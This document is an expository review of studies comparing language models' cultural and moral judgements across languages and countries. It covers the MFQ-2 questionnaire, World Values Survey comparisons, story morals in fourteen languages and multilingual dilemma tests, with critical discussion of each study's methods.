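Hu and colleagues conclude that models have a "machine culture" of their own, which they describe as statistical regularities rather than beliefs or values. Their results do show that the human contrast between East and West describes these models poorly. But they tested only one model from each country, and the two also differ in company, size and training methods, so the effect of country cannot be isolated. The researchers used one wording for each task, relied on other models to score the pictures and open answers,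 and did not check those scores against human ones. They also did not include a questionnaire on interdependence, so they did not retest the first half of Lu and colleagues' claim. None of the three teams tested a model released in 2026.

### Why the answers might differ

Lu and colleagues think the models reproduce cultural patterns in their training text. If Chinese writers mention family more often when they recommend insurance, a model trained on Chinese text will do the same when it writes in Chinese. Advice about mental health gives this idea some support. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, ChatGPT-4o rated how likely it was to recommend that a depressed friend see a therapist, averaging 81 when the message was in English and 72 when it was in Chinese.

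But the text in a language is not a fair sample of what its speakers think. Fortune (2026) describes research in which models answered the same political questions in Chinese and English. GPT-4o's answer in Chinese was more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions than its answer in English 84 per cent of the time. The researchers also found, across 37 countries, that models tended to describe a country with less press freedom more favourably in its own main language than in English. The models may have learned from what a state allowed people to publish, which can differ greatly from what people say in private.

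Another difficulty is that people in many countries use English. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI’s hidden cultural tendencies* (2025) mentions Singapore and Malaysia, where many people speak English but, in the researchers' view, hold collectivist values. If a model's English training text is mostly American, users there may get advice that suits Americans better than people in their own countries.

If text alone explained the differences between languages, changing the language should produce similar shifts on related tasks, but in the newer models it mostly did not. Some of the differences may come from translation instead. In *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, models rated humans and AI systems on qualities such as creativity. For productivity and emotional perceptiveness, they rated humans and AI differently in English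 but not in Chinese. Translating the Chinese terms back into English showed that only these two had shifted in meaning. The Chinese word for "productive" stressed efficiency, and the phrase for "emotionally perceptive" stressed being considerate. For a third quality, intrinsic worth, the translation was sound but the ratings still differed between languages, though the difference was only just reliable, so translation explained part of the difference but probably not all of it.

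The blame task in which Hu and colleagues found their clearest support for an effect of language has a similar problem. In English, a coworker called "Z" at a "company" keeps arriving late. In Chinese, he is Xiao Li, a familiar way of addressing a younger colleague, and he works at a *danwei*, a word for a workplace that long meant a state employer responsible for its workers' housing and welfare. A Chinese speaker might judge Xiao Li more gently than Z for reasons unrelated to a holistic style of thought. The effect was also very small, at 0.06 points for blaming the individual and 0.12 for blaming the group.

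The third possible influence is the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from text. Hu and colleagues think this training gives models a cheerful assistant's manner that hides cultural differences. When asked in English how often it would ideally feel various calm and pleasant emotions, ERNIE 4.5 gave the highest possible score in all 100 runs. A hundred people would not agree so completely. Researchers cannot detect a cultural preference from a scale when every answer is at the top.

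This explanation is plausible, but Hu and colleagues inferred it from the finished models. ERNIE 4.5 was enthusiastic, while GPT-4o used almost no excited words when it described its ideal state, which suggests that further training did not make every model equally cheerful. Companies may train their assistants to have different manners. To measure the effect of further training, researchers would have to ask one model the same questions before and after it, in both languages. They could separate the effect of translation by wording each question several ways in each language and checking whether answers differ more between languages than within one.

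### What a model's score could mean

Sun and Wang object that researchers who give a language model a collectivism scale confuse imitation with a real social orientation, because the model has no group. A woman who reads "I respect decisions made by my group" can think of her family or her colleagues and remember what she did when she disagreed with them. She may misremember or give an answer that makes her look good, but the statement is still true or false of her.

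The score might still describe something useful about the model's answers, even though the objection is right about the self. Psychologists usually accept a scale as valid if related items agree with one another, if rewording makes little difference, and if the score predicts what the respondent does elsewhere. A model's answers could meet these conditions even if it has no self to report on. Lu and colleagues found that seven measures gave results in the same direction for GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, and GPT-4's choice of slogan was consistent with them. The newer models in the other two studies gave much less consistent answers, so a user would learn little from a single questionnaire score about how those models answer other questions.

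Another, simpler explanation for the slogans is that the model may use the language of a question to infer who is asking, or whose answer the questioner wants. A company that asks for advice in Chinese probably sells insurance to Chinese customers, and a good human consultant would take that into account. This would explain why an English instruction to be a person living in China had much the same effect as asking in Chinese. The score would then measure the model's prediction of what a Chinese speaker would say, which researchers can check.

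The difference between a model's Chinese and English answers does not show whether the model answers as people do. A model could give more interdependent answers in Chinese and still be far from what people in China say, or it could exaggerate the difference between Chinese people and Americans. Sun and Wang recommend comparing models' answers with people's. Researchers would need to give the same questionnaire to models and to people from many countries, and compare both the average answers and how widely they vary.

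## A moral questionnaire answered by nineteen populations and by language models

Researchers can compare the moral views of different populations with the answers of language models by using the second Moral Foundations Questionnaire, or MFQ-2. Its developers gave it to people in nineteen countries and published the average and spread of the answers for each country. Other researchers have since given it to language models.

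### From three ethics to six foundations

The questionnaire is based on moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. They looked for moral concerns found in so many societies that people are probably born ready to acquire them. They settled on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity as the concerns on which each culture builds its own morality. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) say in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* that this list is consistent with Shweder's three ethics and expands on them. Roughly, care and fairness belong to autonomy, loyalty and authority to community, and purity to divinity.

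The theory goes beyond Shweder's claims, because a foundation is supposed to produce quick, automatic reactions and to have an evolutionary history. A questionnaire can show whether people who agree with one statement about loyalty also tend to agree with others, but it can't test the claim about evolution.

Haidt and his collaborators developed the original questionnaire largely with visitors to an English-language academic website. In many populations outside the West, answers to statements about the same foundation were only weakly correlated. Critics also complained that "fairness" mixed up two ideas, that everyone should get the same and that people should get what they earn. The new version therefore splits fairness into two scales, making six in all, with six statements each. People rate how well each statement describes them or their opinions, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well).

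| Foundation | What it concerns | One of its six statements |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Avoiding harm to others | "We should all care for people who are in emotional pain." |
| Equality | Equal treatment and equal outcomes | "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income." |
| Proportionality | Reward according to merit | "I think people who are more hardworking should end up with more money." |
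| Loyalty | Standing by one's group | "Everyone should defend their country, if called upon." |
| Authority | Respect for leaders and traditions | "I think obedience to parents is an important virtue." |
| Purity | Avoiding bodily and spiritual degradation | "I believe chastity is an important virtue." |

### How the team built it

Atari and colleagues wrote 116 statements and tested them all on 840 people in India and the United States. They then tested 90 of them on 971 people in those countries and Iran, and 71 on 1,549 people in the United States, Ecuador and China. After each test they dropped statements that did not fit their scale or that repeated others. They gave the remaining 50 to 3,902 people in nineteen new countries, about 205 in each, and kept the best 36.

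The nineteen countries are more varied than most psychological samples, with five in Africa, five in Europe, six in Latin America and Oceania, and three in the Arab Gulf and East Asia. The team tried to match each country's mix of ages, sexes and political views. But it recruited through online panels, and the Kenyans, Nigerians and South Africans answered in English, so people who read only Swahili or Hausa could not take part.

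Splitting fairness into equality and proportionality worked well, because the correlation between the two averaged only 0.21. It ranged from about zero in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. A Belgian who wants equal incomes is thus about as likely as other Belgians to want hard workers to earn more.

The purity scale is less coherent, which is consistent with doubts that purity is a single concept. Responses to two statements about chastity and virginity are closely related, but they are only weakly related to responses to a statement about preferring natural medicines. A statement that people should treat the body "like a temple" fits the authority scale better than the purity scale.

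### How the foundations fit together

Atari's team also drew a network for each country, with the six foundations as points. A line between two points shows how closely people's scores on those foundations are related after controlling for the other four. In American data from the original questionnaire, the network had two almost separate parts, one containing care and fairness and the other containing loyalty, authority and purity. Psychologists had often treated this division as a general feature of morality.

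The American division between protecting individuals and holding groups together did not appear in most of the nineteen countries. In sixteen, all six foundations formed a single group. Ireland and New Zealand had two groups, with care and equality in one and the other four foundations in the second. Peru also had two, but there equality was grouped with purity. The American division may therefore be a local pattern.

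Authority had the strongest links to the other foundations in fourteen countries, loyalty in three, equality in Belgium and proportionality in Morocco. In those fourteen countries, a person's authority score predicts their other scores better than a score on any other foundation does. People there do not necessarily value authority most. The Irish, for example, scored higher on care than on authority. Each network was based on about 205 people, so a single country's result could easily change in a new sample.

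Countries culturally further from the United States tended to have higher average scores on all six foundations, and the relationship was strongest for purity. Muslims averaged 3.94 on purity, Christians 3.21 and people without a religion 2.45. People also differed a good deal within each country. On care, every country except Japan averaged between 3.62 and 4.38, while individual scores typically lay about three-quarters of a point from their own country's average, so where someone lives is a poor guide to how much they care about suffering.

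### When two averages can be compared

A higher average is evidence of greater concern only if the questionnaire works in the same way in both countries. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. They suppose that a person's answer to a statement depends on an underlying concern:

answer = *a* + *b* × concern + chance

Here *b* is how strongly the concern affects the answer, and *a* is how readily people in that country agree with the statement whatever their concern. To compare averages, researchers need both numbers to be about the same everywhere. Suppose the statement about treating the body like a temple is also a popular slogan for healthy eating in one country, which raises *a* there by one point. A woman in that country would then answer 4 where a woman elsewhere with an equal concern for purity would answer 3. If the other five statements worked the same way in both countries,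 the women's purity scores would differ by a sixth of a point despite their equal concern.

Atari and colleagues checked how often these numbers differed between countries. By a common rule, averages are comparable if no more than a quarter of the values differ. For *a*, the share was about 5 per cent for care, 11 for proportionality, 17 for authority and 22 for equality. Loyalty only just passed, at 24.6 per cent, and purity failed, at 39.5 per cent, with the temple statement differing most. Comparisons are therefore least safe on purity, where countries seem to differ most. Even so, a few faulty statements are unlikely to explain the whole gap between Egypt's purity score of 4.19 and Ireland's 2.51.

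The test can detect a statement that is out of line with the rest of its scale, but it misses any fault that all six statements share. One such fault is the reference-group problem, which Kitayama raised in defence of his theory about Japan: people judge themselves against those around them. Suppose two men each consult their parents before every important decision. One lives in a town where sons consult their parents about everything, and he considers himself fairly independent. The other lives in a town where hardly anyone does so, and his friends tease him for being dutiful. If the first rates himself 3 on respect for parents and the second 5, their ratings reverse the actual difference between the towns.

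People in different countries may also use the rating scale differently. Japan had the lowest average of the nineteen countries on five of the six foundations. Japanese people may care less about most of these moral concerns, or they may be more reluctant to choose high numbers. Researchers can partly allow for this by comparing each score with the same country's average across all six foundations. Japan's purity score (2.63) is close to Ireland's (2.51), but it is only 0.1 points below Japan's overall average, while Ireland's is 0.8 points below its own. Egypt's purity score almost equals its overall average, so by this measure Japan is closer to Egypt than to Ireland.

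The correction also removes any real difference in how much people care about morality overall. The MFQ-2 therefore gives better evidence about which moral concerns a population puts first than about which population cares more about morality.

### Six models answer for nineteen countries

Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, gave the MFQ-2 to a small and a large model from each of three families: Llama from the American company Meta, Mistral from Europe and Qwen from China. Each model received a short prompt with the task and the name of the country whose perspective it should take. Münker ran each combination of model and country 50 times and compared the answers with Atari's human averages.

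For each model, the table gives Münker's average distance, the countries whose people it came closest to and furthest from, and the number of statements on which its answers differed reliably between countries.

| Model | Average distance | Nearest | Furthest | Statements that varied by country (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.64 | Egypt | Japan | 21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.01 | Nigeria | Japan | 21 |
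| Mistral 7B | 3.49 | Japan | Egypt | 2 |
| Mistral 123B | 1.04 | Morocco | Japan | 32 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.82 | Belgium | Japan | 34 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.14 | South Africa | Japan | 33 |

It is safer to read the distances as a ranking than as points on the scale. A model that answered 5 to every statement would be only about 2.3 points from the Japanese averages, but Münker reports a distance of 4.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. The reported distances may be totals across several foundations.

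Münker concludes that the models flatten moral diversity and represent Western countries better than others. His results support the first claim for some models. Llama 3.1 8B's averages for different countries were closer together than people's were, especially on authority and loyalty. Mistral 7B's averages were more spread out, but on 34 statements the differences between countries were no larger than chance would produce, or could not be tested. Three of the other models did change their answers with the country on nearly every statement, but the changes may have been in the wrong direction or too small. With 50 very similar runs, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

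The second claim does not fit his figures. Averaged over the six models, the distance was 1.42 for the African countries and 1.57 for the European ones, and South Africa had the smallest of all. The distance seems to depend more on how high a population's ratings are. Egyptians gave high ratings on most foundations, and Japanese people gave low ones. A model that gives high ratings for every population will be close to Egypt and far from Japan, as Llama 3.1 8B was, and one that gives low ratings for every population will do the opposite, as Mistral 7B did. Münker takes the poor results for Japan as a sign that models have trouble with East Asian morality, but they might only have trouble with a population that rarely picks 4 or 5.

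### Estimating the average person's answers

In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues asked models to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would rate the statements, rather than to role-play a respondent. Atari and Jesse Graham, who had both worked on the MFQ-2, were among the co-authors.

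*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the human answers came from 90,802 people and were weighted to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. The researchers asked versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each question ten times, collecting 103,680 answers. They ran similar tests on Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro.

The GPT models tended to overestimate the overall moral concern of some Western countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia, and to underestimate that of Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They overestimated care in particular and underestimated purity. The researchers measured overall error as Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared errors on each foundation. This error was largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

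The same pattern appeared when the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in their own languages and prompted the models in those languages. They also repeated the test with data from 63 countries and a different theory, which divides morality into seven kinds of cooperation. So neither English nor the choice of questionnaire seems to explain the result. Language can still affect a model's answers. Aksoy (2024) gave the MFQ-2 to four models in eight languages and found that their answers differed substantially between languages.

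Zewail says in UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026) that models portray non-Western nations as "less morally concerned than they actually are". The study supports the narrower claim that the models predicted people's ratings badly. If Nigerians choose high numbers more readily than Canadians, part of the models' error is about how people use the scale, and the ratings cannot show how morally concerned either population actually is. The samples were also recruited online, so they probably overrepresent people with more education and more contact with the outside world.

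Münker and Zewail disagree about which countries models get most wrong. They tested mostly different models and gave them different tasks. A model told to answer from an Egyptian perspective may exaggerate Egyptian views, while a model asked for an estimate may stay close to a safe middle value.

An earlier study by Atari and other colleagues, *Which Humans?* (2023), also pointed to a Western bias. They compared GPT's answers to the World Values Survey with those of people around the world. The further a population was culturally from the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled that population's, with a correlation of −0.70. GPT was not told which country to answer for, so the result is little evidence of how well a newer model can predict a named country's answers.

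### Divorce, bribes and political violence

The World Values Survey and a 2013 Pew Research Center survey cover particular acts instead of broad concerns. In the first, people in 55 countries rated 19 acts, such as divorce, taking bribes and political violence, from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). In the second, people in 39 countries said whether each of eight acts was morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue.

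Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, tested many older or smaller models using sentence probabilities instead of direct questions. They measured the probability of a sentence under each model when it said that an act is right in a given country, and compared it with the probability when the same sentence said the act is wrong. They then correlated these scores with the survey averages. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

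The largest GPT-2 model tested scored 0.01 on the World Values Survey. Llama 2 70B scored −0.33 there and −0.60 on the Pew survey, so it tended to favour what people condemned. Gemma 9B did better, scoring 0.44 and 0.57 respectively. A related paper, *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025), reports that models tended to understate the differences between countries.

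In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) found much higher correlations for 20 models, most of them newer. They asked each model to recall a country's norms about an act, reason about whether people there would accept it, and give a score from −1 to 1. Claude 3 Opus's scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the World Values Survey, GPT-4o's had 0.89, and the lowest of the 20 had 0.67.

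Newer and larger models probably do know more about other countries, but the method must explain part of the improvement, because Llama 3.3 70B scored very differently in the two papers. Its correlation with the World Values Survey was 0.04 in the first paper. In *EvalMORAAL*, it was 0.66 with a very similar sentence-probability method and 0.75 when the model reasoned first. The two papers rescale the scores slightly differently, but that kind of rescaling cannot change a correlation. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that even relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" can change a model's moral choices, so a model's score depends partly on how it is tested.

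The *EvalMORAAL* models also did better in Western regions, where the correlation averaged 0.82, than in the rest, where it averaged 0.61, with weak results in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East. This agrees with Zewail's findings, though correlations are hard to compare between regions. If people in one region condemn almost everything on the list, their answers vary less from item to item, so errors of the same size will lower the correlation more.

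The survey averages also have problems. *EvalMORAAL* counts a refusal or a "don't know" as exactly neutral, so a country where a fifth of people decline to answer and everyone else says "never justifiable" scores −0.8 instead of −1. In the Pew data, "not a moral issue" also counts as neutral. A country where everyone says drinking is not a moral issue would therefore get the same score as one where half the people condemn it and half approve. Turiel would say the first country has no moral rule about drinking, while people in the second have a moral disagreement about it.

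Language models reduce cultural differences more on some moral questions than on others. In *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that models judged uncivic behaviour strictly, with little variation between countries, and stayed close to WEIRD values on personal and bioethical questions. Their answers on political violence varied more.

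### Correlation, level and spread

A correlation of 0.90 sounds as if the model almost reproduces the survey. But *EvalMORAAL* calculates it over every pair of a country and an act together, which rewards a model for knowing that people nearly everywhere judge stealing more harshly than divorce. In this invented example, a model gives the same answers for two quite different countries:

| Act | Strict country | Permissive country | Model's answer for both |
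|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Gambling | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Divorce | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The correlation over the six pairs is 0.89, the same as GPT-4o's, even though this model cannot distinguish between the countries. GPT-4o may well be able to, but researchers would have to check each act separately to see whether GPT-4o's scores rise and fall with the survey results across countries.

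A model's country averages can correlate perfectly with the real ones even if the values are wrong and its answers vary far less than people's do within each country. The next table illustrates this with Atari's purity scores for five countries and an invented model. The model's average for each country is 2 plus 0.4 times the true average, and its repeated answers for each country barely vary. "Spread" means the standard deviation.

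| Country | People's average | People's spread | Model's average | Model's spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 2.51 | 0.93 | 3.00 | 0.20 |
| Peru | 3.00 | 0.82 | 3.20 | 0.20 |
| South Africa | 3.40 | 0.94 | 3.36 | 0.20 |
| Nigeria | 3.80 | 0.77 | 3.52 | 0.20 |
| Egypt | 4.19 | 0.63 | 3.68 | 0.20 |

The correlation between the two sets of averages is 1, because the model puts the countries in the right order and keeps the gaps between them in proportion. But it rates Ireland half a point too high and Egypt half a point too low, which reduces the gap between them from 1.68 to 0.68.

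Real models also make errors of this kind. The best group of models in *EvalMORAAL* all had correlations of at least 0.85 on the World Values Survey, but they missed the average judgement of political violence by 0.41 on a scale with a range of 2, which is nearly two points on the survey's own scale from 1 to 10. Their error for drinking alcohol was less than half as large.

The invented model also overestimates the Western country and underestimates the two highest-scoring countries, much as Zewail's models did, but it is not biased towards the West. It overestimates Ireland because it pulls every country towards the middle and Ireland's score is low. Japan could help researchers separate the two explanations, because it also scores low but is not Western. A model biased towards the West should underestimate Japan, while a model that flattens differences should overestimate it. Münker's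 table suggests overestimation, since five of his six models were furthest from Japan and four of those five were closest to high-scoring African countries. However, Zewail reports the Western pattern for different models, so flattening may not fully explain that pattern.

The model's answers also vary too little to represent people far from the average. If Irish scores follow a bell curve, about one person in twenty scores 4 or more on purity. The model's Irish answers would almost never reach 4, so anyone who used them in place of a survey would conclude that such people do not exist. Zewail asked about the average person, so the answers cannot show whether a model has learned about these high scorers. A researcher could make the model's repeated answers vary more by raising the temperature, and might even match the spread of the Irish scores. But the extra variation would be random, so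 it would not reproduce the differences between devout people and their neighbours.

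## Moral stories and dilemmas in many languages

People rate general statements in questionnaires such as the MFQ-2, but children learn much of their community's morality from stories about particular people, including the children themselves. Researchers have begun to test language models on similar material by asking a model to find the moral of a story, or to judge a dilemma and explain its verdict, and then comparing its answers across languages.

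### Stories about a child's own misdeeds

In a 1997 study, the psychologist Peggy Miller and her colleagues compared how families in Taipei and Chicago told stories about their own children. They observed a small group of middle-class families in each city, each with a child of two and a half, and recorded more than 200 stories that came up unprompted in ordinary life at home. Families in both cities told such stories routinely, but those in Taipei told stories about the child's past misdeeds several times as often as those in Chicago.

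Parents in the two cities also used the stories differently. A parent in Taipei might bring up an old misdeed when the child had just misbehaved again, ask the child what happened, and finish by stating the rule. In one conversation, a mother reminded her child of crying in class over a sticker the teacher had withheld, and said the crying made her lose face. The Chicago parents mostly told stories to entertain or to show the child in a good light, and tended to play down a misdeed or treat it as funny.

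Miller's team connected the Taipei stories with a Confucian tradition of teaching through examples. The Chicago parents may have cared just as much about good behaviour, since parents can also correct a child on the spot. But children in Taipei learned that other people may discuss their faults openly and expect them to join in, while those in Chicago learned that a good story about them is a flattering one. The sample was too small to represent either city, and parents may have chosen stories to impress the observer. Even then, their choices would reflect whether they thought a story about a child's bad behaviour would make a good impression.

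### Fourteen stories in fourteen languages

Readers can also draw different lessons from the same story. In one of Aesop's fables, a hardworking ant refuses to share its food with a hungry grasshopper. One reader may conclude that hard work is rewarded, and another that those who have plenty should share. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) tested whether language models' interpretations vary as much as people's.

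They took Wikipedia plot summaries of 14 novels from 14 countries, each with a different main language, and used software to translate every summary into all 14 languages. For each version, three people who spoke the language and lived in a matching region each wrote a moral, for a total of 588. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and five smaller models did the same task, with a prompt to imagine being a native speaker who had grown up in the relevant country.

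The first measure was semantic similarity. Software turns each sentence into a list of numbers, or vector, so that sentences with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

It is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when the sentences are unrelated.

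| Two morals for the same story | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two people, same language | 0.43 |
| A person and GPT-4o or Gemini, same language | 0.47 |
| Two people, different languages | 0.42 |
| Gemini in two languages | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o in two languages | 0.68 |

The two large models' morals were closer to people's morals than people's were to one another's. This does not mean the models are better readers, because an average is usually closer to each individual than the individuals are to one another. If every pair of human morals had a similarity of 0.43, the average of a very large number of them would have a similarity of about 0.66 (the square root of 0.43) to each. The large models therefore seem to have given somewhat more typical answers than individual people did. The smaller models matched people less well.

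The large models' morals were also much more alike across languages than people's, which Wu and Piper see as a possible lack of cultural sensitivity. But people who wrote in different languages differed only slightly more than people who wrote in the same language. This gap of about 0.01 may not be reliable, because the paper gives two different p-values for it, 0.054 and 0.005. Most of the human variety came from differences between individuals, and the models mainly lacked that kind of variety. The experiment collected only one moral from each model for each version of a story, so it cannot show how much a model would vary within a single language.

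The instructions may also have made the models' answers more conventional. The prompt told the models to express values "important and widely accepted in your culture", while people only had to give the story's central lesson. A model following this instruction would probably avoid a bleak or eccentric moral, even if some local readers would think of one.

For the second measure, people from the same 14 backgrounds read five of the stories and made about 2,100 choices between pairs of morals. They strongly preferred morals written for the story they had read to morals written for another story, and slightly preferred morals by people from their own background. They also preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones, even when the human author shared their background. A moral close to the average would appeal to many readers, and GPT-4o may also have written more fluently than people doing a short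 paid task. The choices show which morals readers found acceptable, but not which they would have written themselves.

The third measure classified the morals by the ten basic values in Shalom Schwartz's theory, which include security, power and benevolence (concern for people close to oneself). The models' morals expressed common values such as security and benevolence even more often than people's did, and rarer ones such as power, achievement and pleasure less often. However, GPT-4o and Gemini also did the classifying. They agreed on 85 per cent of the labels, but both may recognise a value more easily in a sentence that names it than in a proverb.

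### The moral of a detective story

One of the novels is a Dutch detective story, *De Cock en een strop voor Bobby*. The morals suggest a plot in which an experienced policeman hides the truth to protect someone. The table lists shortened English versions of some of these morals.

| Language | GPT-4o | Gemini | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Pursue justice only by fair and legal means. | Whoever sows evil reaps regret. | Anyone can make a mistake, however sure they are. |
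| French | Justice and protecting loved ones matter more than appearances. | Breaking the rules can sometimes do good. | Not every truth is good to reveal. |
| Korean | Justice wins in the end, and wrongdoers pay. | Justice must sometimes go beyond the law. | Sometimes not knowing is a remedy. |
| Swedish | Justice may mean taking the law into one's own hands. | Justice can cost a person their honour. | Even a moral policeman may commit crimes for someone he loves. |

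GPT-4o used the word "justice" in nearly all of its 14 morals for this story, and Gemini used it in half. Only one of the 14 people in the published sample used it. Others wrote about mistakes, selflessness or the evil in everyone. The Korean reader's answer resembles the Korean proverb "not knowing is medicine", and the French reader's is a French saying. Both readers seem to have used an expression their communities already had for such situations, though one reader is too few to represent a community.

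The example also shows a weakness in the similarity measure. GPT-4o's Arabic moral forbids what its Swedish moral allows, yet the measure may rate the two as similar because both concern justice and the law. Wu and Piper report a score of 0.83 for two human-written morals about the meaning of life, one that it comes from a person's passions and the other that the search for it does not follow a straight line. The measure seems to detect a shared theme more easily than a shared lesson, so the models' lessons may have varied more than their scores suggest. But one answer per language is too few to show whether GPT-4o would regularly defend the law in Arabic and vigilantes in Swedish.

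### Dilemmas in six languages

A moral need not say whether anybody in the story did wrong. To study verdicts and reasons together, another team of researchers gave dilemmas to 13 models that anyone can download. The models answered in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The dilemmas came from four collections:

| Collection | Source of the dilemmas and human judgements | What the models judged |
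|---|---|---|
| MoralExceptQA | English | 148 cases in which breaking a rule might be acceptable |
| ETHICS | English | Cases about justice, duty, well-being, virtue and common sense |
| CMoralEval | Chinese | 6,072 cases |
| UniMoral | Each of the six languages | 194 dilemmas per language |

The models' verdicts often changed with the language. On the collections originally in English, their verdicts differed from their English ones in 18 per cent of cases when they answered in Spanish and 21 per cent in Chinese. Their English verdicts generally matched the human judgements best, even on the Chinese collection and on UniMoral, where speakers of each language had judged the dilemmas. The models tended to do worst in Arabic and Hindi.

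Some of these changes look more like mistakes than moral disagreements. In one case, a person stops exercising with a trainer because the trainer is taking a break after overworking. A model accepted this excuse in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, gave no readable verdict in Hindi, and rejected it in Arabic. Its Arabic explanation was that the trainer could no longer train effectively, so continuing with her would be pointless, which is a good reason to accept the excuse.

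The scores point to the same problem. On the justice cases, Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.81 in English and 0.13 in Hindi, where 1 means perfect agreement with the human judgements. Tossing a coin for each answer would give a score of about 0.5 if the correct answers were evenly split. A score far below that suggests the model mixed up the labels or often failed to give a usable answer. It is poor evidence that the model had adopted a Hindi-speaking community's idea of justice.

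### The reasons behind the verdicts

The researchers then studied explanations from Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate model. A second model, Llama 3.3 70B, rated how strongly each explanation relied on ten ethical theories. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges acts by their effects on everyone's well-being, dominated in every language except Hindi, where reasoning from duties and rules was stronger. The explanations also followed similar steps in all six languages, such as stating the problem and applying a principle. The team concluded that language affected the models' verdicts more than how they reasoned.

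This conclusion may be right, but the prompts made similar reasoning more likely. Many of them told the model which kind of ethics to apply, and one described it as an expert in utilitarian ethics. The researchers used equivalent prompts in every language, so they supplied part of the common reasoning they found. They also took the explanations from one model and the labels from another, so a tendency of either model could affect the result.

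UniMoral also includes MFQ-2 scores from the people who judged its dilemmas. The researchers used these scores to test whether a model's choices in a language followed the moral concerns of its speakers, and found only scattered links. Concern for care did not reliably predict the models' choices in any of the six languages, and no moral foundation did in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. However, with only 194 dilemmas per language, the test could easily have missed weak links.

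### Searching the training text

The team also tried to trace moral reasoning back to a model's training text. They used OLMo 2, a mainly English model whose training text is public, and searched that text for passages that matched its answers word for word. Only about 3 per cent of the text in its English answers matched. Nearly all the matches were in the reasoning and explanations, and about 1 per cent were in the verdicts. Correct and incorrect answers contained about the same amount of matching text, so copying did not seem to explain the model's correct answers.

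Most of the matching pages were in the same language as the answer, but many had little to do with morality. The Chinese answers often matched articles about the video-game industry and websites that offer to write students' essays. The Spanish answers often matched a dictionary entry for "whip". The English matches were more relevant and included a textbook chapter on ethical decision-making and a Christian pastor's blog.

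These results make it unlikely that OLMo 2 simply repeats moral judgements it has memorised, but they do not show where its judgements came from. A model could learn from many novels that sons look after their parents, even if its answer about a particular son shares no long phrase with any of them. To find out whether certain texts matter, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without them, which is expensive.

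### Thirteen acts and one language at a time

Vicario and colleagues studied only verdicts, in a working paper from the IMT School in Lucca. They asked GPT-4o-mini to rate how justifiable 13 acts are, such as tax evasion, divorce and political violence, on the ten-point scale used in the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. They asked each question ten times in each language the surveys had used, then calculated a score for each country, weighting its languages by the share of people surveyed in each.

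The model's ratings varied between languages, just as other models' answers to questions about the self differed between Chinese and English. But they came closest to people's views in English-speaking and Western European countries, and overall they differed less between WEIRD countries and the rest of the world than people's views did. Most of this convergence came from personal and bioethical questions, such as abortion and divorce, on which the model stayed close to WEIRD values. The paper also says that the model was more restrictive on these questions than people outside WEIRD countries, but this is probably a slip, because people in WEIRD countries were more accepting.

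The model's answers on political violence varied more between countries than people's did. People nearly everywhere condemned it, but in many languages the model gave ratings nearer the middle of the scale. This extra variation made the model less like the populations it was supposed to resemble.

The study's design also guaranteed some uniformity. It used only Spanish for a dozen countries and territories, including Mexico, Chile and Argentina, and the prompt did not say where the user lived, so the model could not distinguish Mexicans from Chileans, regardless of what it had learned about them. The study tests what happens when a user changes only the language. The answers from GPT-4o-mini, now an old and fairly small model, varied by language on some subjects but did not faithfully reflect cultural differences.

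### When the verdict and the reason come apart

A model can give the same verdict in two languages for different reasons. Suppose someone asks whether a woman may take a job abroad while her father is ill. The model might answer yes in both languages, but cite her right to a career in one and her brothers' ability to fulfil the family's duty to him in the other. Vicario's method would record perfect agreement, although the second answer implies that a woman without brothers should not take the job. Kohlberg scored the reasons people gave in the Heinz dilemma because people can reach the same verdict by different reasoning.

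Conversely, a model might weigh the daughter's gain against the father's suffering in both languages but reach opposite verdicts because it rates his need higher in one than in the other. A researcher who saw only the verdicts might mistake this for a difference in moral principles.

Even when an answer includes both a verdict and a written reason, researchers cannot assume that the reason produced the verdict. In the six-language experiment, the models wrote a step-by-step thought process, then a verdict, then a brief explanation. Because a model predicts each word from the text before it, the thought process could influence the verdict but the explanation could not. The researchers combined the thought process and the explanation when they looked for ethical theories, so their results mix possible influences on the verdict with later justifications.

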